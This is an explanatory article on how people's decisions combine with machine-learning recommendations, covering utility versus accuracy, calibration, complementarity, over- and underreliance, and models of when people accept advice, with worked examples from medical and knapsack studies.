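# How human decision-makers change the utility of machine-learning recommendations

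## Who decides, and how the result is scored

In AI-assisted decision-making, a machine-learning model (a program that learns from past cases how to answer new ones) recommends an answer, and a person decides whether to follow or overrule it. Doctors work this way with software that reads scans, and *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) mentions content moderation and hiring among other uses. A better model therefore helps the patient or job applicant only if its recommendations lead the person to make better decisions.

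A joint decision is one that a person makes after seeing a model's recommendation. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reanalyses data from 12 radiologists who classified 120 knee lesions on MRI scans with the help of a simulated AI system. Each radiologist gave an unaided diagnosis, saw the system's recommendation, and then gave a final diagnosis, which was the joint decision. The unaided diagnoses were right 76% of the time, the recommendations 80%, and the final diagnoses 77%.

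The radiologist and the model may have different information. In a clinic, the doctor may have examined the knee and heard how the injury happened, while the model may have learned patterns from more scans than any doctor will see in a career. The actual state of the knee determines who was right, and Sühr and colleagues assume that every case has such a true best answer, whether or not anyone ever learns it. Often nobody does, because establishing a diagnosis beyond dispute can take several specialists. A healthcare company will then usually train and test its model on doctors' recorded diagnoses, including their mistakes, so a model can score well by agreeing with doctors even when they are wrong.

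### Utility and accuracy

Utility is a score for how good a decision is, given the truth. Sühr and colleagues require that the true best answer get the highest score, that an answer clearly nearer to the truth score higher than one farther away, and that differences too small for anyone to care about leave the score unchanged. In their experiment, people solved a packing puzzle by choosing items of different weights and values for a knapsack with a weight limit. The utility of a packing is its value divided by the best value possible, so a knapsack worth nine tenths of the best one scores 0.9. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the definition only requires that the right answer score higher than the wrong one for each patient. Someone still has to decide how much worse a mistake is for one patient than for another.

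Expected utility is the average of these scores over all cases, weighted by how likely each case is. *Model utility* is the expected utility of always following the model's recommendation. *Joint utility* is the expected utility of the decisions people make after seeing the recommendation. It is averaged over people as well as cases, because two doctors with the same scan and the same advice may decide differently.

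Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is the special case in which every right answer scores 1 and every wrong one 0. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024 and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them. They object that accuracy treats all errors as equally harmful, which is seldom true where the decisions matter. A radiologist who overlooks a tumour (a miss) does more harm than one who sends a healthy patient for a further test (a false alarm).

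The table below is an illustration with invented numbers for 1,000 scans, 100 of which show a tumour. A right answer scores 0, a false alarm −1 and a miss −9.

| | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Average utility per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 20 | 94% | −0.38 |
| Model B | 10 | 90 | 90% | −0.18 |
| Calling every scan healthy | 100 | 0 | 90% | −0.90 |

Model A is right on 40 more scans than Model B but causes about twice as much harm. Model B gives 70 more false alarms than Model A but 30 fewer misses, so it is the better choice if a miss is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. The method in the last row is as accurate as Model B but finds no tumours.

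The nine-to-one ratio comes from practice. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Guidance often recommends advanced surgery, the more extensive kind, when that probability reaches 10%. At that threshold, withholding advanced surgery has a 10% chance of being a miss and performing it has a 90% chance of being a false alarm, so the two risks balance only if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. When clinicians from several countries discussed where the threshold should be, their answers ranged from 5%, which implies that a miss is 19 times as bad, to 40%, which implies that it is one and a half times as bad. So a model has no single utility until someone decides how bad a miss is relative to a false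 alarm, and reasonable doctors disagree about that.

The same case shows that a model's accuracy can fall sharply while its utility barely changes. Among 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, ADNEX at the 10% threshold flagged 414 of the malignant tumours and 164 benign ones. Van Calster and colleagues then rescaled its probabilities to fit these patients better. The rescaled version flagged about 427 malignant tumours and about 269 benign ones, and accuracy fell from 79.4% to 69.1%. They also computed net benefit, a utility measure equal to the share of patients correctly flagged minus one ninth of the share wrongly flagged. It went from 0.443 to 0.444, because the 13 additional cancers found, each weighted as heavily as nine false alarms, roughly offset the 105 additional false alarms. A hospital that chose by accuracy would have thought the rescaled model much worse, although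 the two had almost the same net benefit at the surgeons' own threshold.

### Confidence and calibration

Many models give a probability that their recommendation is right, and people can do the same for their own answers. This probability is called *confidence*. Confidence is *calibrated* when it matches how often the answers are right, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. A predicted probability of disease can be checked in the same way. ADNEX was not calibrated before the rescaling. Its probabilities were too low, since these women had 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted, so correcting them pushed more patients over the 10% line.

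Calibration matters because choosing a threshold from costs assumes that the model's probabilities are correct. Flores and colleagues show that, for a calibrated model, the best threshold equals the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 9, the threshold is 0.1. If the model underestimates risk, it may assign 8% to a woman whose real risk is 12%, and a surgeon who applies the right threshold will make the wrong decision. A doctor who weighs a model's 80% against her own doubts also needs to know whether the predicted outcome occurs in about 80% of such cases.

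A calibrated model can still be useless. Giving each of the 894 women a 49% chance of malignancy would match the overall frequency but would not help anyone distinguish patients by risk. A model can also rank patients well and be badly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would keep the patients in the same order of risk, but even a woman at extreme risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

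### Person alone, model alone, and the two together

Any claim that a model "helps" depends on three expected utilities: that of the person deciding alone, that of following the model's recommendations every time, and that of the person deciding with the model. For the knee scans, scored by accuracy, these were 76%, 80% and 77%. The radiologists were slightly more accurate with the model than without it, but less accurate than the model alone.

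*Complementarity* means that the joint decision is better than both the person alone and the model alone:

joint utility > the larger of (utility of the person alone, model utility)

The knee study fails this test, but another study that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed passes it. In that study, 21 endoscopists diagnosed bowel lesions from video clips. They were right 77% of the time alone and 80% of the time with a model's help, although the model itself was right only 73% of the time. So a model can be less accurate than the people it advises and still improve their decisions, provided that it is right often enough where they are wrong and that they can tell when to follow its advice.

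Researchers have often accepted a weaker standard than complementarity, requiring only that joint decisions beat those of the person alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, call this "human augmentation" and call complementarity "synergy". Across 106 experiments, they found human augmentation on average, but not synergy.

Beating the person alone is the weaker result because it takes no skill when the model is good enough. Steyvers and Kumar (2024) note in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that someone advised by a more accurate model can improve simply by always following it. For example, a radiologist who is right on 76% of scans gains four percentage points by copying a model that is right on 80%. The hospital would get the same gain from automation, where the recommendation becomes the decision with no person involved.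 Unless law or ethics calls for a person, there seems to be little reason to involve the radiologist.

That proviso covers a good deal of medicine and law, though. Where automation is ruled out, the model cannot decide alone, so a hospital considering the software should compare the joint decision with the unaided doctor's. If the joint decision falls short of complementarity, some of the model's value has been wasted, but the purchase may still have been worthwhile.

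The joint decision can also be less accurate than both the person alone and the model alone, or less accurate than the person but more accurate than the model. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) sorts situations by which of the three is most accurate: "complementarity" if it is the joint decision, "automation" if it is the model, and "impairment" if it is the person alone, who would then have done better without seeing the advice.

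### Overreliance and underreliance

When a person using a model makes worse decisions than the better of the two would make alone, the person has followed the model when their own judgement would have done better (*overreliance*), rejected it when the model would have done better (*underreliance*), or both.

On the common definition, set out in the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a person over-relies by accepting wrong advice and under-relies by rejecting correct advice. Both errors are easy to count once the truth is known. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that this definition misleads because it judges decisions by hindsight. Suppose that on a certain kind of scan the model is right nine times in ten and the doctor seven times in ten, and that the doctor cannot tell from the scan when the model is wrong.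 She should follow the model every time. She will then accept a wrong answer one time in ten, which will be counted as over-reliance even though she made the best decision she could with the information she had.

The hindsight count can even lead researchers to diagnose overreliance when people relied on the model too little. Guo and colleagues observe that when people do better with a model than without it but worse than the model alone, the natural diagnosis is that they followed it too little. Yet researchers who applied the common definition to such results found that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, and so called it overreliance. Guo and colleagues propose measuring how often a person sides with the model when the two disagree, and comparing this with how often an ideally rational decision-maker would do so given the same information. Siding with the model more often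 than that is overreliance, and less often is underreliance.

Campagner and colleagues report that in the knee study, the radiologist's first answer and the model's recommendation disagreed 507 times. The model was right in 284 of these disagreements, and the radiologists switched to its answer in only 67. They rejected right advice 238 times and accepted wrong advice 21 times. Nobody has worked out what an ideal reader would have done with those scans, but underreliance seems to be the larger problem, since following the model every time would have produced better results than the radiologists achieved.

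Joint accuracy depends on which recommendations a person follows, as well as how many. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a model that is right on two thirds of cases and a person who follows it on two thirds of cases. If the person overrules the model exactly where it is wrong, joint accuracy is 100%. If the person overrules it only where it is right, joint accuracy is 33.3%.

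This is why a better model may not lead to better decisions. In the knapsack experiment, Sühr and colleagues found that when the model's score rose by 20 points, from 72% to 92% of the best possible value, the joint score rose by only about three points. A better model might even lead to worse decisions if people find it harder to tell when it is wrong. Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Addressing the Synergy Gap* that a slightly less accurate system that people understand and trust could lead to better outcomes, but they do not measure this effect. Sühr and colleagues use the term "collaborative characteristic function" for the function that would show how much joint utility changes when model utility rises by a given amount, and whether it can fall.

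## Writing joint utility as a function of the model's utility

A hospital that buys a better model wants to know how much its doctors' decisions will improve. Sühr and colleagues formalize this question by defining a joint decision. For a case X, such as a patient's symptoms, the model M makes a recommendation, M(X). The person H uses both the case and the recommendation to make a final decision, H(X, M(X)). Y\* is the true best answer, and u(X, Y) is the score that an answer Y earns on case X. H can stand for any way of deciding, from copying the model to ignoring it.

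Sühr and colleagues state their conditions on the score in terms of each answer's distance from Y\*. Two answers score the same if their distances differ by less than a small threshold ε, and the nearer one scores higher if they differ by more than ε. These conditions are compatible only if the distances come in steps. If distances varied smoothly, a chain of answers, each less than ε farther from Y\* than the last, would connect the best answer to the worst, and all of them would have to score the same. The knapsack puzzle avoids this problem because its items have whole-number values, and right-or-wrong scoring avoids it because the distance is either 0 or 1. Sühr and colleagues show that right-or-wrong scoring meets their conditions, so the framework also covers studies that report only accuracy.

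For a single case, they write the average score of people's final decisions as the model's score plus a difference:

average over people of u(X, H(X, M(X))) = u(X, M(X)) + δ

The difference δ is the *human contribution*. It is positive when people improve on the recommendation and negative when they make it worse. Averaging both sides over all cases gives the collaborative characteristic function for the model as a whole:

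Δ(U, M) = U + δ

Here U is model utility, Δ(U, M) is joint utility, and δ is now the average human contribution. δ can be positive even when people replaced many good recommendations with bad decisions.

The equation is true by definition, because δ is the difference between the two utilities. It becomes informative once we know how δ changes from one model to the next. Sühr and colleagues allow the function to take any shape and expect factors such as pay and explanations to change it.

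### The 45-degree line

The function can be graphed with model utility on the horizontal axis and joint utility on the vertical axis. The two are equal along the 45-degree line. A point above the line means people improve on the model's recommendations, and its height above the line is δ. A point below the line means people would have done better, on average, by accepting every recommendation.

If people always followed the model, the points would fall exactly on the 45-degree line, and if they always ignored it, the points would fall on a horizontal line at the level of their unaided utility. Points above both lines show complementarity.

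Real results fall on both sides of the 45-degree line. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) report a result that falls almost on it. They selected questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was least confident, and showed people its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. The table compares their result with those from the two medical studies that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed and from the weakest model in the knapsack experiment. The knapsack scores are percentages of the best possible value, and the others are accuracies.

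| Task | Person alone | Model alone | Joint | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee lesions | 76 | 80 | 77 | −3 |
| Bowel lesions | 77 | 73 | 80 | +7 |
| Knapsack, weakest model | 90.9 | 71.8 | 89.4 | +17.6 |
| Questions the model found hard | 28.4 | 37.7 | 38.3 | +0.6 |

The knapsack result has by far the largest δ, but people who saw the weak model's packings scored slightly lower than people who saw none. That gap may be chance. On the hard questions, the model raised people's accuracy by ten percentage points, but δ was close to zero because people gained mainly by adopting the model's right answers and seldom by catching its wrong ones. A hospital can therefore use δ to see whether a doctor adds anything to the model, but it has to compare joint utility with the horizontal line to see whether the model helps the doctor.

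At the top right-hand corner of the graph, the model is perfect and people cannot improve on it, so δ can only be zero or negative. More generally, the better the model, the less room there is above the line and the more there is below it.

### Why the model matters as well as its utility

The function takes M as an argument as well as U because people can react differently to two models of equal utility. Even on a single case, two wrong diagnoses may both score zero, but a doctor may accept a plausible one and reject an absurd one. Over many cases, two models can make the same number of mistakes on different patients, and a doctor may spot one model's mistakes more easily than the other's. People may also treat the same recommendation differently depending on what they have come to expect from the model that gave it.

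*Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) divides cases into types and makes a more restrictive assumption, that within each type the size of the joint error depends only on the sizes of the person's error and the model's. Even so, the average errors of the person and the model do not determine the average joint error. In the paper's example, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5, and there are two equally common types of patient. On average, the doctors alone are off by 0.75 of a grade and the model by 0.5. If the doctors rely mostly on whichever is worse for each type of patient, the average joint error is 0.79, which is worse than either alone. If they rely mostly on whichever is better, it is 0.53. If they do the same but both their errors and the model's differ more between the two types, it falls to 0.45, which is better than either alone.

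Their numbers can also be recombined so that only the model changes. Suppose that the doctors are off by 1 grade on the first type of patient and by 0.5 on the second, and that they give the model three quarters of the weight on the first type and one quarter on the second. With a model that is off by 0.35 and 0.65, the average joint error is 0.53. With a model that is off by 0.2 and 0.8, it is 0.49. Both models have an average error of 0.5, but the second leads to a lower joint error because it is more accurate on the type of patient for which the doctors give it more weight.

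Sühr and colleagues' framework allows even more variation. Donahue and colleagues give an example that their own assumption rules out. On each of two types of case, the person is wrong 3% of the time and the model 5%, but the joint decisions are wrong 3% of the time on one type and 4% on the other. This could easily happen if the model's mistakes were harder to notice on the second type.

There is therefore no single curve of joint utility against model utility. Models can be 80% accurate in many different ways, and these models can differ in joint utility. Drawing a curve requires choosing a family of models with one member at each level of utility, such as successive versions of a product trained on more and more data. The curve that Sühr and colleagues drew for the knapsack puzzle applies to the six models they tested, and they doubt that models trained on people's own packings would produce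 the same curve. To estimate what it would gain by moving from 80% to 90% accuracy, a hospital has to specify which 90% accurate model it has in mind.

### Counting corrected and spoiled decisions

When every decision is either right or wrong, δ depends only on the model's accuracy and two rates. The *correction rate*, c, is the share of the model's wrong recommendations that end in a right decision. The *wrong-override rate*, w, is the share of its right recommendations that end in a wrong decision. If the question has more than two possible answers, rejecting a wrong recommendation counts as a correction only if the person then chooses the right answer.

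Let a be the model's accuracy. In a share a of all cases the recommendation is right, and people leave a share 1 − w of these right. In the remaining share, 1 − a, the recommendation is wrong, and people correct a share c of these. Adding the two gives

joint accuracy = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

and subtracting the model's accuracy gives

δ = (1 − a)c − aw

The first term is what people gain by correcting errors, and the second is what they lose by spoiling right answers. People improve on the model only if the gain is larger, which means that

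c / w > a / (1 − a)

To improve on a model that is right half the time, people need only correct its errors at a higher rate than they wrongly override its right answers. The correction rate must be more than four times the wrong-override rate at 80% accuracy, more than nine times at 90%, and more than 99 times at 99%. The required ratio rises steeply because a more accurate model leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to override. At 90% accuracy, people can correct only 10 of every 100 recommendations and can wrongly override the other 90.

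The next table is an illustration with invented numbers. Two models each advise on 1,000 cases and are right on 800 of them.

| | c | w | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.5 | 0.05 | 100 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 86% |
| Second model | 0.2 | 0.15 | 40 of 200 | 120 of 800 | 72% |

The two models are equally accurate on their own. With the first, people correct errors at ten times the rate at which they change right answers to wrong ones, well above the required ratio of four, and they raise accuracy by six percentage points. With the second, the ratio is only 1.3, and they lower accuracy by eight points.

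People often fall short of the required ratio. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. The models' advice was right 77% of the time. In 21% of all cases, the advice was right but contradicted the person's own answer, and people adopted it only 34% of the time. In 13% of all cases, it was wrong and contradicted a right answer, and people rejected it 80% of the time. If people always kept an answer that the machine-learning model agreed with, as the paper's model of advice-taking assumes, these figures imply a c of about 0.45 and a w of about 0.18. The ratio is 2.5, but a model with 77% accuracy requires about 3.3. This is a rough calculation from averages across very different tasks, and people did improve on the model in some of them. But it shows how people can reject 80% of the wrong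 advice that contradicts their right answers and still get worse results overall than the model's advice alone.

When a model is very accurate, joint utility depends almost entirely on the wrong-override rate. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people tried to tell deception from truth with the help of a model that was about 90% accurate, and they were right 76% of the time. They must therefore have overridden about 16% of the model's right recommendations if they corrected none of its errors, and about 27% if they corrected them all. People who saw a much weaker model's predictions were right 57% of the time, which was not significantly better than that model alone. The task may be unfavourable for joint decisions, because people are poor at detecting deception unaided and so have little to contribute.

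### What happens when only the accuracy changes

If c and w stayed the same while a model improved, joint accuracy would follow a straight line from c, for a model that is always wrong, to 1 − w, for a model that is always right. It would cross the 45-degree line at a = c / (c + w), which is 91% accuracy with the first model's rates in the illustration. People with those same rates would raise accuracy when the model is below 91% and lower it when the model is above.

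Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, drew this line for breast screening, where a computer tool marks suspicious features on an X-ray film and a radiologist decides whether to recall the patient. They counted only missed cancers, and suggested treating false alarms separately with equations of the same form. Separate equations are useful wherever one kind of error does more harm than the other, since a single c and w would weigh them equally. Their line also shows that even if the tool marked every cancer, radiologists would still miss a share w of them, and only a change in the radiologists could lower that share.

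The straight line is a reasonable guide to small improvements. Strigini and colleagues warn that after a large improvement, radiologists may trust the tool more and look less carefully, which would change both rates. They add that this may happen less in screening, because fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer and the tool rarely misses a cancer, so radiologists may not notice the improvement.

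Yet c and w can change even if nobody behaves differently, because they are averages over easy and hard cases. Strigini and colleagues illustrate the effect of such differences with invented but realistic numbers for patients who have cancer:

| | Share of cancers | Tool fails to mark it | Radiologist misses it when marked | Radiologist misses it when unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% |
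| Hard cases | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% |

Overall, the tool misses 10.4% of these cancers, and radiologists using it miss 18.9%. Strigini and colleagues compare two improvements, each of which cuts the tool's misses to a tenth in one group. Improving the tool on easy cases lowers its overall miss rate to 4.7%, but lowers the radiologists' only to 18.7%. Improving it on hard cases lowers its overall miss rate less, to 6.7%, but lowers the radiologists' more, to 17.1%. The less accurate of the two improved tools produces better joint decisions because a mark barely affects whether the radiologist sees the cancer on easy films, but cuts the chance of a miss from 90% to 40% on hard ones.

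Improving the tool on easy cases lowers the correction rate c from 0.54 to 0.20, even though the radiologists find unmarked cancers of each kind as often as before. The rate falls because the tool now marks nearly all the easy cancers, so most of those it still misses are hard for people too. A correction rate measured with one model therefore cannot be assumed to hold for another, even if the same people use both.

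For the same reason, it is a mistake to average each rate over all patients before combining the rates. In this example, doing so would predict that radiologists miss 17.5% of cancers instead of the correct 18.9%. The tool fails most often on the films where radiologists depend on it most, and separate averages ignore that connection. Strigini and colleagues account for it with a covariance term, which measures how far the two vary together. The calculation with c and w needs no such term, because c is an average over only the cases the model got wrong, and w over only those it got right.

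For a yes-or-no question, if people keep any answer that the model agrees with, c and w are each the product of two other rates. The rate c is how often the person's own answer is right when the model's is wrong, multiplied by how often the person then sticks to it. In the pooled data from Berger and colleagues, people's own answers were right in only about 57% of the cases where the model was wrong. In the rest, they had made the same mistake as the model, so more confidence in their own judgement would not have helped. The rate w is how often the person's own answer is wrong when the model's is right, multiplied by how often the person then refuses to switch. Being more stubborn raises both c and w, so it helps only if people are more stubborn when they are right. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* traces the joint result to how much of the model's evidence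 the person already has, whether the person is aware of that overlap, and how much they trust the model.

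## When the person either accepts the recommendation or solves the case alone

The correction and wrong-override rates record what people did with one model. Predicting what they would do with a different model requires a theory of how they decide. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues proposed a very simple one in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2021), and several later theories start from it. In this theory, the model gives a recommendation and its confidence in it, and the person either accepts the recommendation as it stands or ignores it and solves the case alone.

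A right decision adds 1 to utility and a wrong one subtracts β, which is at least 1. Solving the case alone also subtracts λ for the time and effort, whether or not the answer is right.

| | Right decision | Wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1 | −β |
| Solve | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

Let p be the model's confidence, and let a now stand for the person's accuracy when solving a case alone (in the previous section it was the model's accuracy). If the model's confidence is calibrated, accepting earns p − (1 − p)β on average, which equals (1 + β)p − β. Solving earns (1 + β)a − β − λ. A person who wants the higher of the two accepts when

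p ≥ a − λ / (1 + β)

The last term expresses effort as an equivalent gain in accuracy. Turning a wrong decision into a right one is worth 1 + β, so an effort of λ is justified only if it raises the chance of being right by at least λ / (1 + β). Suppose that a doctor is right on 95% of scans and that λ is 0.2. She should accept any recommendation with at least 90% confidence if β is 3, but only those with at least 94% if β is 19. In both cases she will sometimes accept advice that is less reliable than her own judgement, because the difference is too small to justify the effort. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) propose moving this threshold with a bonus for solving cases correctly.

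Expected joint utility, which Bansal and colleagues call team utility, then has one formula on each side of the threshold:

- at or above the threshold, where the person accepts: (1 + β)p − β
- below the threshold, where the person solves: (1 + β)a − β − λ

The model's confidence appears only in the formula for accepted cases.

### Why accuracy below the threshold adds nothing

The numbers in the next table are invented for illustration. The person is always right when solving a case (a = 1), effort costs 0.5 and an error costs 1, so the threshold is 0.75. Solving earns 0.5 per case and accepting earns 2p − 1. Both models are calibrated.

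| | Steady model | Sharp model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the person accepts | 50%, at 90% confidence | 60%, at 98% confidence |
| Cases the person solves | 50%, at 70% confidence | 40%, at 50% confidence |
| Model accuracy | 80% | 78.8% |
| Model utility | 0.600 | 0.576 |
| Joint utility | 0.650 | 0.776 |

The person earns an average of 0.65 with the steady model (0.8 on half the cases and 0.5 on the other half) and 0.776 with the sharp model (0.96 on 60% of cases and 0.5 on the rest). The sharp model is slightly less accurate, but the person accepts fewer wrong answers from it (1.2% of all cases instead of 5%) and has to solve fewer cases alone.

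Both joint utilities are higher than the 0.5 the person would get alone, but only because utility takes effort into account. The person would be more accurate alone than with either the steady model, where joint decisions are right 95% of the time, or the sharp one, where they are right 98.8% of the time.

The sharp model is only 50% accurate on the cases that the person solves, but this does no harm because the person ignores its recommendations there. Raising its accuracy on those cases to 70% would bring its overall accuracy to 86.8% and leave joint utility at 0.776. The improvement would matter only once the model's confidence passed 75%.

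Ordinary training does not account for the threshold. It usually minimises log-loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives the true answer a lower probability, and it counts every case equally. A sufficiently flexible model could fit all cases well, but a simpler one, such as a model that separates two groups of points with a straight line, may be able to improve on some cases only by getting worse on others. Bansal and colleagues argue that it should get worse on the cases the person will solve anyway.

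### Training a model for joint utility

To test the idea, Bansal and colleagues trained models to maximise expected joint utility, using the same values of a, λ and β as in the illustration. They trained a linear model and a small neural network on each of two synthetic datasets, Scenario1 and Moons, and four real ones: German loan records, credit-risk records from the company FICO, criminal records for predicting who will reoffend, and MIMIC hospital records for predicting which patients will die in hospital. No people took part, and the calculations assume a person who follows the rule exactly.

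Training from scratch failed because a new model has low confidence on most cases. The person would solve those cases, so small changes to the model don't change the score. Bansal and colleagues therefore started with the model produced by ordinary training and trained it further.

The table gives two measures of the result for the linear models, before and after the further training. *Expected* utility uses the model's predicted probabilities. *Empirical* utility is the sum of the payoffs from the decisions the simulated person would have made.

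| Dataset | Model accuracy | Expected joint utility | Empirical joint utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario1 | 0.858 → 0.693 | 0.524 → 0.626 | 0.593 → 0.654 |
| Moons | 0.885 → 0.865 | 0.687 → 0.766 | 0.790 → 0.784 |
| German loans | 0.754 → 0.739 | 0.529 → 0.529 | 0.594 → 0.575 |
| FICO | 0.729 → 0.482 | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
| Reoffending | 0.669 → 0.499 | 0.485 → 0.500 | 0.520 → 0.500 |
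| MIMIC | 0.881 → 0.877 | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |

(For Scenario1, the paper's text gives the new expected utility as 0.606, but three of its tables report a gain of 0.102, which makes it 0.626.)

In the twelve comparisons across linear models and neural networks, expected utility rose in ten and accuracy fell in eleven. Empirical utility rose in only three, all on synthetic data, and fell in every comparison on real data. The linear model for Scenario1 shows that a much less accurate model can produce better joint decisions, but Bansal and colleagues built that dataset to resemble the example they use to explain the idea.

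### Why expected and empirical utility disagreed

Bansal and colleagues first suspected that training had become stuck at a poor solution. To test this, they cut the datasets down to two features each and searched linear models exhaustively, a method that cannot get stuck, but the mismatch remained. When they searched for the highest empirical utility instead, they found improvements on four of the six datasets, but the gain on the real datasets was at most 0.007. They attributed the mismatch to a common problem in machine learning, where improving the score used in training does not always improve the measure that matters.

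A more specific cause may be their formula for accepted cases, which replaces p, the chance that the recommendation is right, with the probability that the model gave to the true answer. This substitution would be correct if the model drew its recommendation at random in proportion to its probabilities, but it always recommends the more likely answer.

Suppose a person accepts a calibrated model's recommendations in 100 cases where its confidence is 90%, with the payoffs above. The model is right in 90 cases and wrong in 10, so the person earns an average of 0.8 per case. The formula gives 0.8 for each right recommendation and −0.8 for each wrong one, which averages only 0.64. If the model made the same recommendations with 100% confidence, the formula would give 1 for each right one and −1 for each wrong one. The average would rise by a quarter, to 0.8, although no decision had changed.

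Statisticians call a score *proper* if stating an honest probability gives a forecaster the best possible average score. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) shows that scoring a forecast by the probability it gave to the true answer is improper, because the best strategy is to claim certainty. The formula used by Bansal and colleagues therefore rewards exaggerated confidence on the cases that people accept, although they write that expected utility rewards calibrated confidence.

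The MIMIC results fit this explanation. Before the further training, expected utility was 0.694, well below the empirical utility of 0.800. Afterwards the two were almost equal, at 0.760 and 0.765, as they would be if the model's confidence had moved close to 100%. Exaggerated confidence can also explain why empirical utility fell. If a linear model becomes more confident in general, its confidence in some doubtful cases rises above the threshold, and the person accepts recommendations that they should have checked. Accepting every recommendation from the retrained MIMIC model would give a utility of 0.754, close to the simulated person's 0.765, which suggests that this person checked very few of them.

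The same fault affects how to interpret the FICO and reoffending results. There the retrained models gave only low-confidence recommendations, so the simulated person solved every case alone, for a utility of 0.5. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the person did worse with the original, more accurate models than alone, because the expected utilities with those models were 0.487 and 0.485. But the empirical utilities were 0.575 and 0.520, so the person did better with the original models than alone, and the further training removed that benefit.

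Empirical utility does not have this fault. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that the loss of a rational decision-maker with a fixed threshold is a proper score because it depends only on which side of the threshold each probability falls on. The same property makes empirical utility hard to train on. A small change to the model usually moves no case across the threshold, so the training method gets no signal about which direction to adjust the model. Bansal and colleagues report that standard training on empirical utility was ineffective.

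### How far people follow the rule

The rule assumes that the person is equally accurate on every case, but scans that are hard for the model may also be hard for the doctor. A doctor might be right on 90% of scans overall but on only 65% of those where the model has 70% confidence. She would do better to accept the model's advice on those scans, but if she applied the rule using her average accuracy, she might solve them herself.

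Mahmood, Lu and Yin (2024) drop this assumption in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*. They assume instead that people keep their own answer when their confidence in it is above a threshold and otherwise take the model's. They trained an image classifier to focus on pictures that people find hard, using disagreement among earlier participants as a sign of low confidence. Then 130 people sorted pictures of everyday objects and dog breeds with help from either this model or an ordinary one.

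| | Ordinary model alone | Retrained model alone | Joint, ordinary model | Joint, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures people were less confident about | 61% | 70% | 57% | 65% |
| Pictures people were more confident about | 85% | 64% | 81% | 85% |
| All pictures | 73% | 67% | 68% | 75% |

The retrained model was 21 percentage points less accurate on the pictures that people were more confident about, but joint accuracy on those pictures did not fall. This is better evidence for the central idea than the 2021 experiments, because real people made the decisions and the researchers counted real outcomes. The size of the gain may not carry over to other models, because Mahmood and colleagues stopped training both models early. Fully trained models would have been so accurate that people could have added little.

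A sharp threshold is a simplification. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people rated their confidence in their first answer from 1 to 5 before seeing a model's answer. They adopted the model's answer 81.8% of the time at the lowest rating and 35.9% at the highest. Confidence therefore matters in the way Mahmood and colleagues assume, but even very confident people often adopted the model's answer. Individuals may still have thresholds, since a group of people with different thresholds would produce the same gradual decline.

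Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, replace the threshold with the probability that a person will accept a recommendation that contradicts their own answer. They estimate this probability from the person's past behaviour. The expected loss on a case is then the model's loss times the probability of acceptance, plus the person's own loss times the probability of rejection. A model's mistake therefore adds less to the expected loss when the person would probably reject it. The threshold rule is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1. They tested the method only on simulated people. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, also let acceptance depend on how often the model agrees with the person.

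Bansal and colleagues also assume that people believe the model's stated confidence. If that confidence is 90% but the model is right only 70% of the time, a person who believes it will accept the recommendation and earn 0.4 per case in the illustration, less than the 0.5 from solving the case alone. Holstein and colleagues let the person's accuracy vary from case to case but keep this assumption.

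In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge from a model's stated confidence whether its answer was right. They estimate that people at first treated a stated 50% as about 65%. With feedback after every answer, people learned to correct for the model's bias. When the model was overconfident, their judgments were correct 55% of the time in the first ten of fifty rounds and 87% in the last ten. When high confidence meant that the model was probably wrong, many never adapted, and 44% of participants were still judging correctly no more than 60% of the time in the later rounds. Experience can therefore partly replace calibration, but a doctor who learns the true diagnosis months later, or never, gets far less feedback than these participants.

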